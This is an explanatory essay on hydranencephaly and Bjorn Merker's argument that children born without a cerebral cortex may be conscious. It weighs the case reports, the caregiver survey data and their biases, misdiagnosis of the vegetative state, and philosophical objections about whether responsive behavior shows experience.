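Blocked carotid arteries may not fully explain the damage. *Post‐ischemic disruptive sequences* reports autopsies of three cases, none of which revealed why the carotid arteries would have closed. All three had serious disease of the placenta, and two also had damage in other organs from a poor blood supply, so the whole fetus may have been short of oxygen. This matters for Merker's argument because such a shortage could also harm the brainstem. If a child with hydranencephaly responds to very little, the missing cortex may not be the only reason.

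Arteries at the back of the brain supply the tissue that most often survives. Merker lists the lower inner part of the occipital lobes (which process vision), the base of the temporal lobes, and strips along the midline that can reach into the frontal lobes. According to *Hydranencephaly*, the condition also usually spares the thalamus, basal ganglia, midbrain and cerebellum. A typical child therefore has more left than what Merker calls the upper brainstem, and is closer to a rat without a cortex than to one without a telencephalon.

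Hydranencephaly is easy to confuse with two other conditions.

| Condition | What happens | Cortex | Skull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydranencephaly | The hemispheres die after they have begun to form | Mostly or entirely missing | Closed |
| Severe hydrocephalus | Fluid collects inside the hemispheres and presses them outward | Thin and distorted, but present | Closed, often enlarged |
| Anencephaly in the strict sense | The upper end of the embryo's neural tube fails to close | Never develops properly | The top is missing |

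(Merker uses "anencephaly" more loosely, as a family name that includes hydranencephaly.)

The confusion with hydrocephalus matters most. Surgeons can drain the fluid through a tube called a shunt, and a child whose cortex was only compressed may then develop quite well. A shunt also relieves pressure in hydranencephaly, but it can't restore dead cortex. If doctors mistook severe hydrocephalus for hydranencephaly, they would see a surprisingly capable child who appeared to have no cortex. McAbee (2000) acknowledged in *Prolonged survival with hydranencephaly* that some of the long-term survivors in the medical literature may have had a condition of this kind.

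Diagnostic confusion also makes it hard to say how common hydranencephaly is. Published estimates include one in 5,000 continuing pregnancies and fewer than one in 10,000 births.

An affected newborn may look normal, and some families learn of the condition only months later, when the child misses developmental milestones. According to Scientific American, a light held near the child's head makes the skull glow. During the first year the children usually develop stiff or weak muscles, and often have seizures, trouble controlling their temperature, and lung problems from inhaling food or fluid.

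Estimates of survival vary a lot. *Unveiling what is absent within*, a report on anesthesia for a patient with the condition, says that most die within weeks or months but that survival past the age of five is becoming more common. McAbee's two patients lived for 66 and 24 months, and his review of earlier reports found survival of up to 19 years. Aleman and Merker (2014) plotted the survival of 357 people with the diagnosis. A small and roughly constant fraction died in each period, which contradicts the belief that nearly all die in the first weeks. The sample could still have missed babies who died before they were diagnosed or listed.

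### Four children at home

The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues Gregory Holmes and Paul Byrne published the best-known case reports in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999). They described four children aged 5 to 17 who had no cortex or almost none. On the standard view, all four should have been in a permanent vegetative state.

Shewmon's team studied the children at home with their families. According to Andersson's *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?* (2020), nobody had documented the abilities of such children in that setting before. Home is a sensible place to observe them because a child with severe disabilities may do very little at a clinic when tired, uncomfortable and surrounded by strangers.

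Across the four cases, the team reported that the children could tell familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones. They also interacted socially, had some useful vision, turned toward things, had musical preferences, reacted with appropriate emotions and learned associations. The team summed this up as "discriminative awareness," and Merker says that all four children met the criteria for consciousness used in an ordinary neurological examination.

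Some of these behaviors are more informative than others. Almost any working nervous system can react to a loud noise. Responding differently to a parent and a stranger requires the child to have retained something from earlier encounters, and it's harder to explain as a fixed reflex. But the child might be recognizing only one cue, such as a voice. Newborns prefer their mother's voice to another woman's, and few people would conclude from this that they know who she is.

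Four children can't show what most children with hydranencephaly are like, especially since Shewmon and his colleagues reported them because they were responsive. However, the standard view applied to every such child, so one good case would be enough to refute it if the child really had no working cortex. The phrase "near-total" leaves room for doubt about that, so the argument depends heavily on whether the remaining tissue worked.

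### How a diagnosis could make itself true

The subtitle of the 1999 paper calls the developmental vegetative state a "self-fulfilling prophecy." Shewmon and his colleagues thought such a prophecy could largely explain why so few children without a cortex seem conscious.

A prognosis that a child will never be aware of anything could plausibly be self-fulfilling. Doctors who are sure of it have little reason to recommend glasses, physical therapy or play, and may treat complications less vigorously. The child then has less to respond to and less chance to practice. Some die before anyone can find out what they might have learned. The next doctor to see such a child finds little sign of awareness and takes that as confirmation of the prognosis.

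The Multi-Society Task Force on PVS, a group of American medical societies, defined the persistent vegetative state in its 1994 guidance, *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*, and included severe congenital malformations among the causes. Merker wants doctors to examine each child before they apply the label "vegetative". He also thinks doctors form their impression at the worst time, because they see the children most in the first year, when medical emergencies are common, and may see them much less once medication and other treatment have made them stable.

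McAbee's report shows how much a judgment of awareness depends on the examiner's standard. At five and a half, one of his patients could make sounds and smile. He slowly turned his head toward sounds, music and the side where someone was drawing his blood. The report says that he had "no definite awareness of the environment." Someone using Merker's description of hydranencephaly could list nearly the same facts as orienting and emotional expression. McAbee's caution is reasonable, because a slow turn of the head doesn't show that the boy could tell one person or tune from another. But the case shows how difficult it is to infer a child's responsiveness from a label in a medical file.

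Doctors also misdiagnose adults, and Merker notes that they more often classify a conscious patient as vegetative than the reverse. In 1996 Keith Andrews and colleagues reported that 17 of 40 patients who came to their unit with a diagnosis of vegetative state were aware. Most of the 17 were blind or had severely impaired vision, and all had severe physical disabilities. Children with hydranencephaly often have both problems.

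This makes the self-fulfilling prophecy plausible but doesn't show how often it happens. Families may also play more with a child who smiles back, so responsive children would tend to get more stimulation even if stimulation made no difference. To test whether stimulation matters, researchers would need to compare children with similar scans and early health who received different care.

### What Merker read and saw

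Merker wanted more evidence than the medical literature offered, so in February 2003 he joined an internet support group for the parents and caregivers of children with hydranencephaly. By the time of his 2007 paper he had read more than 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200 that described something informative about a child. (A later survey of caregivers, which he carried out with the group's founder, Barb Aleman, asked more systematic questions.)

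In October 2004 Merker spent a week with five of the families, who had gathered for a holiday that included visits to Disney World. The children were between ten months and five years old. According to Science News, each was born without roughly 80 percent of the brain. Merker watched the children in public and in private, and recorded four hours of video.

Merker found the children with hydranencephaly awake and often alert. They turned toward events around them or reacted emotionally, most readily to sounds but also to conspicuous sights. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs or cried when displeased. He could distinguish many degrees of crying. In play, a familiar adult could take a child from smiling to giggling to laughing with great excitement. One of his photographs shows a three-year-old girl's reaction when her parents placed her baby brother in her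 arms.

The children also reacted differently to familiar voices and favored particular toys, tunes or videos. Some seemed to expect these things at their usual time of day. A few, despite their severe motor disabilities, took the initiative by kicking trinkets hung in a special frame around them, or by pressing a switch to start a favorite toy. They showed pleasure or excitement when these actions worked.

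The children's use of switches to start toys suggests that they had learned what their actions would do, but an excited child who moves more will also hit a switch more often. Psychologists separate these possibilities in healthy babies by running a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile, so that kicking moves it. They compare the baby's kicking with that of babies whose mobile moves just as much regardless of what they do. If the first group kicks more, excitement at the moving mobile can't be the reason. Researchers could test a child's use of a switch in the same way, by having the toy sometimes start by itself.

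Merker's evidence has other limits. He saved under 5 percent of the messages he read, and chose them because they were revealing. The group included only parents whose child had survived long enough for them to join, and they probably wrote more often about good days than uneventful ones. People who love a child may also see meaning in a chance movement, but parents have thousands of hours to learn what their child's movements mean, while a neurologist may have 20 minutes. Merker's own week with the families provides a partial check on their reports, because he saw the same kinds of behavior. His evidence is good enough to show that some children diagnosed with hydranencephaly do much more than the label "vegetative" implies, but not how many do.

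### The absence seizures

Merker says that the children have absence seizures, and he gives special weight to these brief lapses, which Penfield and Jasper used to argue for their centrencephalic system. Parents recognize the seizures, say things like "she is off talking with the angels," and have no trouble noticing when the child is back.

An absence seizure interrupts consciousness, so only someone who has been conscious can have one. Merker therefore calls the children's absence seizures "a weighty piece of evidence." When Behrendt took the phrase to refer to the children's signs of pleasure, Merker corrected him, saying he had applied it only to the seizures.

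The argument is clever, but it depends on a diagnosis that is hard to confirm in these children. Neurologists normally confirm an absence seizure by its EEG pattern, which spans both hemispheres. A child with almost no hemispheres can't produce that pattern in its usual form, so the diagnosis would have to rely mostly on how the child looks during a lapse. The lapses could be a different kind of seizure or, in some cases, just staring.

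Even when a seizure is confirmed, the parents see only a break in responsiveness. Calling it a break in consciousness assumes that the child was conscious before the seizure. A user can also tell when a computer freezes and when it starts responding again, but this doesn't show that the computer is conscious.

If a child stops looking, listening and smiling all at once during a lapse but continues to breathe and swallow, the lost responses probably depend on some shared state. That fits Merker's idea of a central system better than the idea that the responses are many separate reflexes.

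### Gamper's "midbrain being"

Most children with hydranencephaly have some cortex left, but one girl whom the Austrian neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926 had none. Gamper called her a human "midbrain being." He filmed her and studied her brain under the microscope after she died at about three months old. According to Merker, she had no neural tissue above the thalamus, and the thalamus itself didn't work.

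Merker is most interested in the girl's smile, which nobody can attribute to remaining cortex. Humans smile and laugh differently from our closest ape relatives, so he infers that the human brainstem contains mechanisms for specifically human behavior.

This is convincing but limited. Newborn babies smile in their sleep, apparently not in response to anything, so a smile can be little more than a pattern of muscle movements. To argue that the girl enjoyed something, we would need to know that she smiled at some things and not at others. The anatomy is much clearer in her case than in those of Shewmon's children, but the behavior Merker cites from it is much simpler.

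*Anencephaly*, a review, takes a bleaker view of babies born without hemispheres, claiming that their brainstems show almost no functional organization. It was written after a dispute over organ donation. In 1995 the ethics council of the American Medical Association said that doctors could take organs from living anencephalic newborns, but it withdrew the opinion after an outcry. Gamper's girl may have been an exception, since anencephaly often damages the brainstem as well as the forebrain. The conflicting accounts show that "born without a cortex" covers very different brains, so neither the best nor the worst case represents them all.

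The review also mentions that the absence of the cerebrum causes stiffening and extreme irritability. Merker lists arching of the back among the signs that a child dislikes something, and sometimes it may be, but stiff muscles can also cause it. The smiles and laughter that parents can bring on with a familiar game are better evidence of emotion, because they are easier to connect to a particular event.

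### Controlled tests

A few psychologists have tested infants without hemispheres under controlled conditions. In 1971 Yvonne Brackbill reported on the orienting reflex, the turn toward something new, in an anencephalic infant. In 1978 Frances Graham and colleagues recorded another such infant's heart rate. It slowed briefly in response to sounds, as a healthy person's often does when they notice something interesting, but at an earlier age than is usual. A developing cortex might partly suppress this response in healthy newborns, though one infant is weak evidence.

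Other researchers studied learning. In 1976 Deiker and Bruno used sensory stimulation to reinforce blinking in a person without a cortex. In 1980 David Tuber, Gary Berntson and colleagues reported that a premature infant with hydranencephaly could learn associations. They also studied the infant's healthy twin, who was a useful comparison because the two had shared a womb and been born equally early. Berntson's group reported further evidence of such learning in 1983.

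These experiments suggest that the parents aren't imagining everything. A human infant without most of the forebrain can detect new events and learn to associate one with another. But simple associative learning doesn't require much of a brain. Sea slugs can do it, and researchers have found forms of it in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain. Reports of the most complex behavior, such as recognizing a parent or sharing a joke, come from observations without experimental controls.

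Reinhard Werth tested vision more strictly in *Residual visual function after loss of both cerebral hemispheres in infancy* (2007), which compared five children who had lost both hemispheres with 30 infants aged 5 to 12 months. He used forced-choice preferential looking, in which an observer has to judge from a child's gaze where a target has appeared. The five children didn't respond to anything more than 5 degrees from the center of their gaze, about the width of three fingers at arm's length, but two of them could hold their gaze steadily on something and follow it.

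This result is mixed for Merker. The two children could control their gaze without hemispheres, which fits his theory. But they failed to turn their eyes toward things that appeared off to the side, which is one of the colliculus's main functions. Damage to the optic nerve could explain the failure, because the colliculus can't respond to signals that never reach it. Researchers could check whether the retina and optic nerve still carried signals from the edges of the visual field.

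### Could the remaining cortex explain it?

Several commentators thought remaining cortex might explain what Merker saw. Coenen suggested the children may have some experience because parts of their thalamocortical system still work. Daniel Collerton and Elaine Perry said Merker's case would be stronger if he could show no relationship between how conscious a child seemed and how much cortex remained. Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees pointed out that hydranencephaly covers a range of malformations, and that nobody knew how much cortex the children he described had lost. Merker prints scans of a child with the condition, but they come from a radiology teaching file, so they don't show how much cortex the children he observed had.

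Walter Freeman thought that the hippocampus and other cortex outside the neocortex do much of the brain's integrating, and he asked how much of this tissue remained in Merker's examples. This is a good question to ask about children with hydranencephaly, because the hippocampus gets most of its blood from the arteries at the back of the brain. It could survive when the rest of the hemisphere dies.

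Merker answers that surviving tissue may have lost its connections to the thalamus, or may prove under a microscope to be largely scar tissue. The long-range connections between cortical areas, which many theories of consciousness rely on, have also mostly gone. This is a strong point against theories in which widely separated areas share information, but a weaker one against theories in which signals passing back and forth within one region, such as the visual cortex, are enough for some experience.

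In his most interesting answer, Merker compares the children's hearing with their vision. Occipital cortex, which normally handles vision, often survives in these children, while auditory cortex rarely does. If the surviving cortex explained their behavior, they should see better than they hear, but they generally hear well and see poorly. Merker attributes this pattern to the pathways below the cortex. The brainstem's hearing pathways are usually intact, but the optic nerve gets its blood from the same arteries whose failure destroys the cortex. McAbee's patient fits this account, since his brainstem's electrical responses to sound were normal and he turned toward sounds.

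The evidence from hearing is good. If a child without auditory cortex turns toward her mother's voice, auditory cortex isn't responsible for the response. The evidence from vision adds little, because Merker's explanation is that the children see poorly when too little information gets past the eye. Their surviving visual cortex might be healthy but receive too little input.

The visual cortex could also help with hearing. In people who are blind from birth, the occipital cortex often responds to sound. In a child with hydranencephaly whose optic nerves are damaged, surviving occipital tissue might do the same if it still had the right connections. This is speculative, but it means we can't infer what a surviving area does in an unusual brain from what it usually does.

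A structural brain scan can show that some cortex remains, but not whether it works. EEG can help, since it often detects little or no cortical activity in hydranencephaly, but scalp electrodes may miss a small patch near the midline. The most direct test would be to play sounds that a child reliably reacts to and see whether the remaining cortex responds. This would be difficult with functional MRI, because children with hydranencephaly may need anesthesia to keep still, and anesthesia would suppress the reactions under study.

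Collerton and Perry's suggestion may be more practical. Researchers could measure the surviving cortex in many children, rate each child's behavior without knowing the scan results, and see whether the two are correlated. They would also have to measure brainstem damage, because a more severe injury before birth could harm both the cortex and the brainstem. Otherwise they might attribute a child's worse performance to missing cortex when brainstem damage was the main cause.

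Merker concedes that his account is preliminary and that remnant cortex may contribute something. He adds that some children live without any cortex, and that nobody had yet studied their abilities systematically. Those children could provide much better evidence for his strong claim if their abilities were anything like those of the four children Shewmon described.

### Does a brainstem develop differently without a cortex?

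Even if the remaining cortex does nothing, the children's brainstems could still be unusual, because they developed without the cortex that normally sends them so many signals. Shewmon and his colleagues proposed that the children's abilities might reflect "vertical" plasticity. Structures lower in the brain would take over some of the missing cortex's work, as a neighboring part of the cortex may do when a stroke damages one area.

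Merker thinks no such explanation is needed. On his theory, a human brainstem should be able to do what these children do. Evidence from the rats that lost their cortex as adults gives his view some support, but humans depend on the cortex more than rats do.

Early damage can change how a brain develops. *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage* describes someone who had no primary visual cortex and severely impaired vision, yet could judge the direction of fast-moving dots perfectly and said he could see them move. Brain imaging showed activity outside the areas that normally respond to motion. Children who are blind in part of their visual field because of damage before birth can sometimes process things there without being aware of them, while similar children with later damage don't. But most of the cortex was still there to reorganize in these cases,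 so they make vertical plasticity more believable without showing that a midbrain can take over the cortex's functions.

During development, huge numbers of young cells migrate outward to build the cortex. David Edelman wondered whether structures deeper in the brain might grow more elaborate without this migration, though he admitted that nobody had verified it. This idea fits anencephaly better than hydranencephaly, in which the cortex has usually begun to form before it dies.

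The timing may instead help Merker explain why the children do better than adults with comparable damage. In their commentary on his paper, the anesthesiologists Roland Brusseau and George Mashour write that the final connections between the thalamus and the cortex form at around 26 weeks of pregnancy, though they note that estimates differ. A cortex that dies before then has had little chance to influence the brainstem, so the brainstem would never have come to rely on its signals and wouldn't suffer the sudden loss that Merker thinks disables it in adults.

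Plasticity would affect Merker's two main claims differently. If a child's brainstem has reorganized and now supports experience, then a human being can have experiences without a cortex. His strong claim would be true of that child, but it might not be true of a brainstem that had developed normally. The child would provide even less evidence for the weaker claim, that the brainstem helps constitute experience in people who have a cortex, because their brainstems may never have reorganized in this way.

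Examining the brainstems themselves would help show whether they reorganized after the children lost their cortex or can normally support this behavior. An unusually large colliculus, or pathways that healthy brains lack, would favor reorganization. Ordinary connections in a child who recognizes her family and plays with them would suggest that Merker is right about what the brainstem can normally do. Comparing children who lost their cortex at different ages would help less. If those who lost it earliest did best, their brainstems might have had more time to reorganize, but they might also have depended less on the cortex when they lost it.

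## The survey of caregivers

Merker read parents' messages and spent a week with five families, and he found that some children with hydranencephaly do much more than doctors expect. He could not tell from this how many children do. To try to find out, Aleman and Merker (2014) questioned 108 primary caregivers for *Consciousness without cortex*. Most other evidence came from a handful of case reports or from short visits, but these caregivers had lived with a child at home and had seen the child both well and ill.

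Aleman ran the survey online from March 2006 to the end of May 2007. She recruited through the support group she had founded and a related website, which together reached about 200 families, mostly in the United States. Most of the 408 questions were about health, medication and equipment, because the survey's main purpose was to help families care for the children. The other 106 had some bearing on whether the child was conscious. Of these, 53 were yes-or-no questions, and most of the rest asked caregivers to explain, for example by describing how the child showed recognition.

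The paper doesn't give the ages of the children in the survey. Twenty-nine had already died, so their caregivers answered from memory. The survival curve Aleman and Merker published covers a larger group, born between 1979 and 2011, whose oldest member was 33 when they calculated the curve. They relied on diagnoses by the families' own doctors and didn't examine the children or compare the answers with brain scans.

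### What the caregivers reported

About 90 people answered a typical question.

| Topic | Percentage who answered yes |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Can hear, 93; turns head to sound, 86; is aware of surroundings, 81; reacts to room lights going on or off, 77; can see, 31 (another 39 chose "sometimes") |
| Recognition | Knows immediate family, 91; one person can comfort the child more than another, 89; recognizes certain voices, 88; can tell family from strangers, 83 |
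| Emotion | Feels pain, 96; cries, 91; smiles, 89; shows fear or dislike, 67; has tantrums, 41 |
| Preferences | Has a favorite activity, 61; a favorite position or piece of equipment, 51; a favorite toy, 43 |
| Communication | Makes sounds, 93; can call attention to self, 67; understands what people say, 38; has a yes/no response, 15; uses any words meaningfully, 14 |
| Initiative | Anticipates events, 37; activates switches purposefully, 31; makes choices, 27; reaches for objects, 26; takes turns in play, 16 |

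In a separate question about general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy," 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable," while two couldn't tell.

The written answers are often more informative than the percentages. One caregiver said that a boy relaxed, looked around and smiled whenever he came home. Another described a boy who, when his parents were in the kitchen, squealed until they came to talk to him. Of the 55 people who explained when their child called for attention, 31 mentioned only social situations and 11 mentioned only bodily needs, such as hunger or a wet diaper.

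The survey also shows that some of the behavior Merker had described earlier is not typical. Only 31 percent of caregivers said they could make their child more and more excited by keeping up a game, and the same percentage said their child used switches on purpose. Aleman and Merker suggest that the children's severe motor disabilities may hide some of their initiative. That's plausible, but the survey can't distinguish between a child who wants to reach for a toy but can't and one who doesn't want to.

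Aleman and Merker mostly treated an answer as typical when at least 75 percent of caregivers gave it. Their composite child hears well, sees poorly, distinguishes family from strangers, smiles, cries and reacts to pain, but doesn't understand language. They consider this profile incompatible with a vegetative state.

They didn't apply their own rule consistently. Their composite child responds to his or her name, although only 66 percent of caregivers said their child did. They also say the typical child reacts further to conspicuous sights, citing a question to which 76 percent answered no. And they describe the answers about initiative as too evenly divided to count, citing the questions on spontaneous reaching, yes/no responses and taking turns. Between 78 and 85 percent answered no to those questions, which meets the rule. All of these errors make the child seem more capable. With them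 corrected, the composite child reacts to people and events but rarely starts anything.

Each caregiver described a different child, so the 83 percent figure means that most caregivers thought their own child could tell family from strangers. It doesn't measure whether several observers of the same child would reach the same conclusion, which is the kind of agreement that matters for reliability.

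### Who answered, and about which children

Parents of a responsive child may have more reason to join a support group and stay in it, which would raise the percentages. Some parents may join because their child is doing badly, which would lower the percentages, but these parents may also have less time for a 408-item questionnaire. About 79 caregivers said their child was aware of his or her surroundings. If each came from a different family, and every other family among the 200 in the group would have said no, the figure for the whole group would still be about 40 percent, down from 81. Nobody can do the same calculation for families outside the group.

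Survival also skews the sample toward healthier children. According to *Hydranencephaly*, most affected fetuses die before birth, and parents whose baby died within days had little to report. The results therefore probably overstate what the condition leaves intact on average. This bias matters less to a doctor treating a child who has already survived to age five.

The missing scans are a more serious problem for Merker's theory. If a few of the children had severe hydrocephalus, or if many had working cortex, every answer could be accurate and we would still learn little about the brainstem. The survey would then seem to be better evidence for consciousness without a cortex than it is. Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, argue that the occipital cortex often keeps its blood supply, so there is no obvious reason for it to stop working.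 They cite one case in which a PET scan showed the occipital and frontal lobes taking up glucose, but one scan can't show how common this is.

The answers about hearing and sight count somewhat against this explanation, since they fit the usual state of the children's brainstem hearing pathways and optic nerves better than the usual pattern of surviving cortex. But this argument relies on averages, so it can't show which of the 108 children had enough cortex to matter.

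### The questions and the caregivers' hopes

Several questions required caregivers to judge for themselves what the child experienced. "Is your child aware of his/her surroundings?" is close to asking whether the child is conscious, and "Does your child feel pain?" asks about an experience that a caregiver can only infer. In 70 of the 85 written answers about pain, caregivers cited some form of crying as the sign. Wording like this probably increases the number of yes answers, because a loving parent will find it hard to answer no.

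Other questions were ambiguous. A child who breathes noisily "makes sounds," and a "reaction" to sound could be a startle, which is a reflex. Of 65 written answers about other reactions to sound, 34 mentioned startling. Only the questions on sight and hearing offered a third option besides yes and no. For sight, more caregivers chose "sometimes" than yes or no, so some of the yes answers to the other questions may also mean "sometimes."

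Aleman and Merker looked for signs that hope had influenced the answers. They point out that 91 percent of caregivers had never seen their child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt, and that 74 percent said their child didn't give hugs or kisses. A parent determined to exaggerate could easily have said yes, so this is good evidence that the caregivers weren't simply agreeing to everything. But a child with severe cerebral palsy obviously can't do some of these things, and hope could more easily influence a parent's judgment about whether a smile was for them.

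Nobody examined the children independently, so the size of any such error is unknown. Studies of people with brain injuries have compared relatives' judgments with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standard examination in which a trained assessor looks for specific responses. *The social and family evaluation (SAFE) scale for caregivers* (Magnani, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2024) asked the caregivers of 22 patients which behaviors they had seen in the past 15 days. Twelve reported at least one more advanced behavior than the clinicians had found. However, *Perception of diagnosis by family caregivers in severe brain injury patients* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) asked 101 caregivers to judge a patient's level of consciousness, and only seven put it higher than the examination did. Another 57 agreed with the examination, and 35 put the level lower.

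So relatives don't always overestimate. However, most of these patients had once been healthy adults, and a husband who remembers his wife talking may notice mainly what she has lost. Parents who expected no response at all may be more impressed by a small one. I expect hope made the hydranencephaly answers more positive, but these studies don't show that it did.

Merker's commitment to the theory could also have biased the conclusions toward consciousness. He had argued for years that such children might be conscious, and he helped interpret the answers. Sixty percent of caregivers, for instance, said that their child had spells of staring and unresponsiveness. In discussing these absence seizures, Aleman and Merker conclude that what the child returns to "can only be consciousness," which assumes the point in dispute. They did publish the percentages for questions whose answers didn't support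 their view, so readers can check their summary.

### What a doctor may miss

Doctors' judgments are biased too, mostly toward underestimating what the child can do. Seventy-five caregivers described how their child distinguished familiar people from strangers, and 60 percent mentioned withdrawal, avoidance or distress. One girl either screamed or acted as if she were asleep when a stranger spoke to her or touched her. If that is accurate, a doctor she doesn't know could examine her carefully and see almost no response.

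Signs of awareness are also missed in adults. Andrews, Murphy and colleagues (1996), in *Misdiagnosis of the vegetative state*, identified their 17 misdiagnosed patients by giving them two half-hour sessions a day for six weeks. For 15 of the 17, the only useful movement was pressing a buzzer. One man needed surgery and a special seat first, so the team took 25 weeks to discover that he could communicate with a slight shrug of the shoulder. Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, found signs of awareness in 18 of 44 patients whom hospital teams had unanimously called vegetative. The signs were most often purposeful eye movements, which are easy to miss and which a child with damaged optic nerves may be unable to make.

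Wade, in *How often is the diagnosis of the permanent vegetative state incorrect?*, reviews five studies in which researchers reclassified 80 of 236 patients, but notes that most of the 80 had only minimal awareness. He also warns that hope can mislead experts, citing an international specialist who wrongly believed a man was fully aware. Neither Andrews's team nor Schnakers's studied children born with hydranencephaly, so their studies don't give an error rate for these children. But Andrews's patients were hard to assess because they had poor sight and very limited movement, and the children often have both.

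Doctors therefore have good reason to ask the people who know a patient best. The University of Cambridge's *Clinical Assessment Procedure* cites advice from the Royal College of Physicians that doctors should consider the observations of carers and relatives, and lists failure to consult them among the causes of misdiagnosis. Caregivers can tell a doctor which voice, game or time of day is worth trying, which is useful even if they misinterpret the patient's response.

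### A grandmother's letter

Diana Wrisley, a computer engineer, helped raise her granddaughter Kirsten, who had hydranencephaly and died at age four. Wrisley wrote to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini after reading his response to Merker. She said she appreciated his distinctions between kinds of consciousness but thought he had "ignored reality." Piccinini published her letter in *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*.

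Wrisley reported that Kirsten had learned to say two words, to color and to communicate, and that she showed love. Wrisley asked how a child could do these things deliberately, or have emotions, without consciousness. She also suggested that losing connections in the brain must differ from never having had them, which is close to Merker's explanation of why these children do better than adults with similar damage.

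Wrisley's strongest point is that philosophers were discussing these children without having lived with one. But Piccinini had already accepted, in *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a post on the same site, that the children react appropriately and express emotions and preferences. He says it's hard to tell whether they have experiences, because they can't describe any. Wrisley calls their responses "absolute proof" of voluntary control. Even if she is right about control, she needs a further argument to show that they have experiences.

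Kirsten seems to have been unusual, since only 14 percent of caregivers in the survey said their child used any words meaningfully. Wrisley also writes that Kirsten's midbrain was impaired, but Merker's theory would predict that such a child should do worse. A scan might have shown that she had more working cortex than her family believed, or that her midbrain was healthier. Without a scan, her abilities don't clearly support either side.

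### A better study

Researchers could recruit families through hospitals at diagnosis, so that the sample includes those who never join a support group. They would also need to scan each child to rule out hydrocephalus and relate behavior to surviving cortex, as Collerton and Perry suggested.

The claim that a child recognizes his or her mother's voice would be a good one to test. A hidden speaker could play the mother or one of several unfamiliar women saying the same sentence at the same volume, in random order, while a camera records the child. Everyone else in the room would wear headphones so they couldn't cue the child. Raters would watch the video without sound and guess whether the child had heard the mother or a stranger.

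If the two kinds of voice are equally common, a rater who learns nothing from the child's behavior should be right half the time. Over 20 trials, such a rater would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. In a study of 100 children, about two would still pass by luck, so the researchers should retest those who pass. They should also test every child on several days, at home and in good health. Wade describes a study of 123 adults with disorders of consciousness in which five more examinations changed the initial classification of 44.

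Eye movements would be useful responses too, along with smiles and head turns. About half the caregivers said their child had nystagmus, a repetitive jerking of the eyes, and a few had noticed that it stopped when the child recognized or focused on something. A camera could record when the jerking stops, even in a child who can barely move.

Magnani and colleagues suggest having one person provide the stimulus and another score the response. A mother could play with her child while a clinician scores the child's responses, and then they could switch roles. She could also rate the silent videos herself. If she identified the voices better than strangers did, that would show she can read signals in her child that others miss. If strangers could identify the voices but she did no better than chance, her child would be responding, but she would be misreading the responses.

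## Whether responsive behavior shows experience

If strangers watching silent video of a child with hydranencephaly in the hidden-speaker test could reliably tell when she had heard her mother, nobody could dismiss her recognition as a parent's wishful thinking. But a phone can also recognize its owner's voice, presumably without experiencing anything. So even proof that the child responds to her mother's voice would leave open whether she feels pleased when she smiles.

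### Four ways to read a smile

Merker thinks that when a child with hydranencephaly smiles, the smile expresses a feeling. Behrendt thinks the brainstem can organize such behavior without any feeling. Others say the child is merely awake, like a patient in a vegetative state. Some people, including Piccinini in *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, think it is hard to tell whether the child feels anything.

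Behrendt agrees with Merker that the upper brainstem outranks the cortex in controlling behavior, but he regards the children's signs of pleasure as automatic patterns that suitable stimuli set off. In his view, consciousness becomes useful when an animal has to delay or modify an impulse in the light of past experience, and that may require the thalamocortical complex. He also points to dreams, in which people have vivid experiences that have little to do with what their bodies are doing. Perhaps, then, behavior can also occur without experience.

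Neither Merker's reading of the smile nor Behrendt's is obviously simpler. Behrendt calls his more parsimonious because it explains the smile without adding a feeling. However, he has to assume, as Merker does not, that the same smile at the same kind of event expresses a feeling in a healthy child but not in a child with hydranencephaly.

Observers' impressions don't settle the matter either. Robert Glassman, another commentator, noted that people respond warmly to dolls and animated characters. He suspected that the girl in Merker's photograph, who seems to be looking at someone, was turning toward a sound, as children born blind do.

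Panksepp described a class in which he gave each of 16 students two adult rats, one intact and one that had lost its neocortex three days after birth. After two hours of watching, 12 of the students identified the rat without a neocortex as the normal one. If all 16 had been guessing, the chance of at least 12 making this mistake would have been about 4 percent. The rats without a neocortex were livelier and less timid than the intact ones. Panksepp took this as a sign of how much emotional life survives the operation. A skeptic could reply that the students were judging by liveliness, which doesn't require a neocortex and may not require experience.

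### Is the child only awake?

Coenen thinks the midbrain can keep someone awake but can't give them experiences. He compares its reticular system to a car's engine, which can run by itself but can't take anyone anywhere, and the thalamocortical system to the rest of the car.

Wakefulness may explain why a child's eyes are open, but it doesn't explain why she smiles at one voice and cries at another. Someone who says she is only awake needs another explanation for these responses, such as unfelt processing in the brainstem or some surviving cortex. Coenen attributes them to surviving cortex and allows that the children may have some experience, so he and Merker disagree mostly about which tissue is responsible.

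Merker replies that he never treats being awake as proof of being conscious. He uses responsiveness only the way neurologists do, as a stand-in for awareness in patients who can't speak.

Morin's objection in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* is partly about what researchers want to explain. He cites the psychologist Bernard Baars, who counts an experience as conscious, for experimental purposes, if the person can report it afterwards and someone else can check the report. Watkins and Rees likewise say that researchers generally treat a report, in words or by hand, as the main criterion for consciousness. This rule is sensible in a laboratory, where researchers want to be sure that a volunteer saw something, but failing to meet it is poor evidence that someone has no experience, because no newborn baby can meet it.

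### Is Merker's definition too broad?

Merker quotes a dictionary that defines consciousness in terms of "sensation, emotion, volition, or thought." Collerton and Perry object that sensation, in its most basic form, could mean receiving a signal and responding to it. Most animals with a brain would then be conscious, along with countless machines. Under that definition, finding that rats and children without a cortex are conscious would not be very informative, and would do little to show that the brainstem is responsible for consciousness.

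Merker's general answer is that responding to something doesn't entail experiencing it. He uses "sensation" to mean a sensation that someone has, so his definition excludes thermostats. This resolves the problem with the definition but not with the practical test, because an observer sees only the response.

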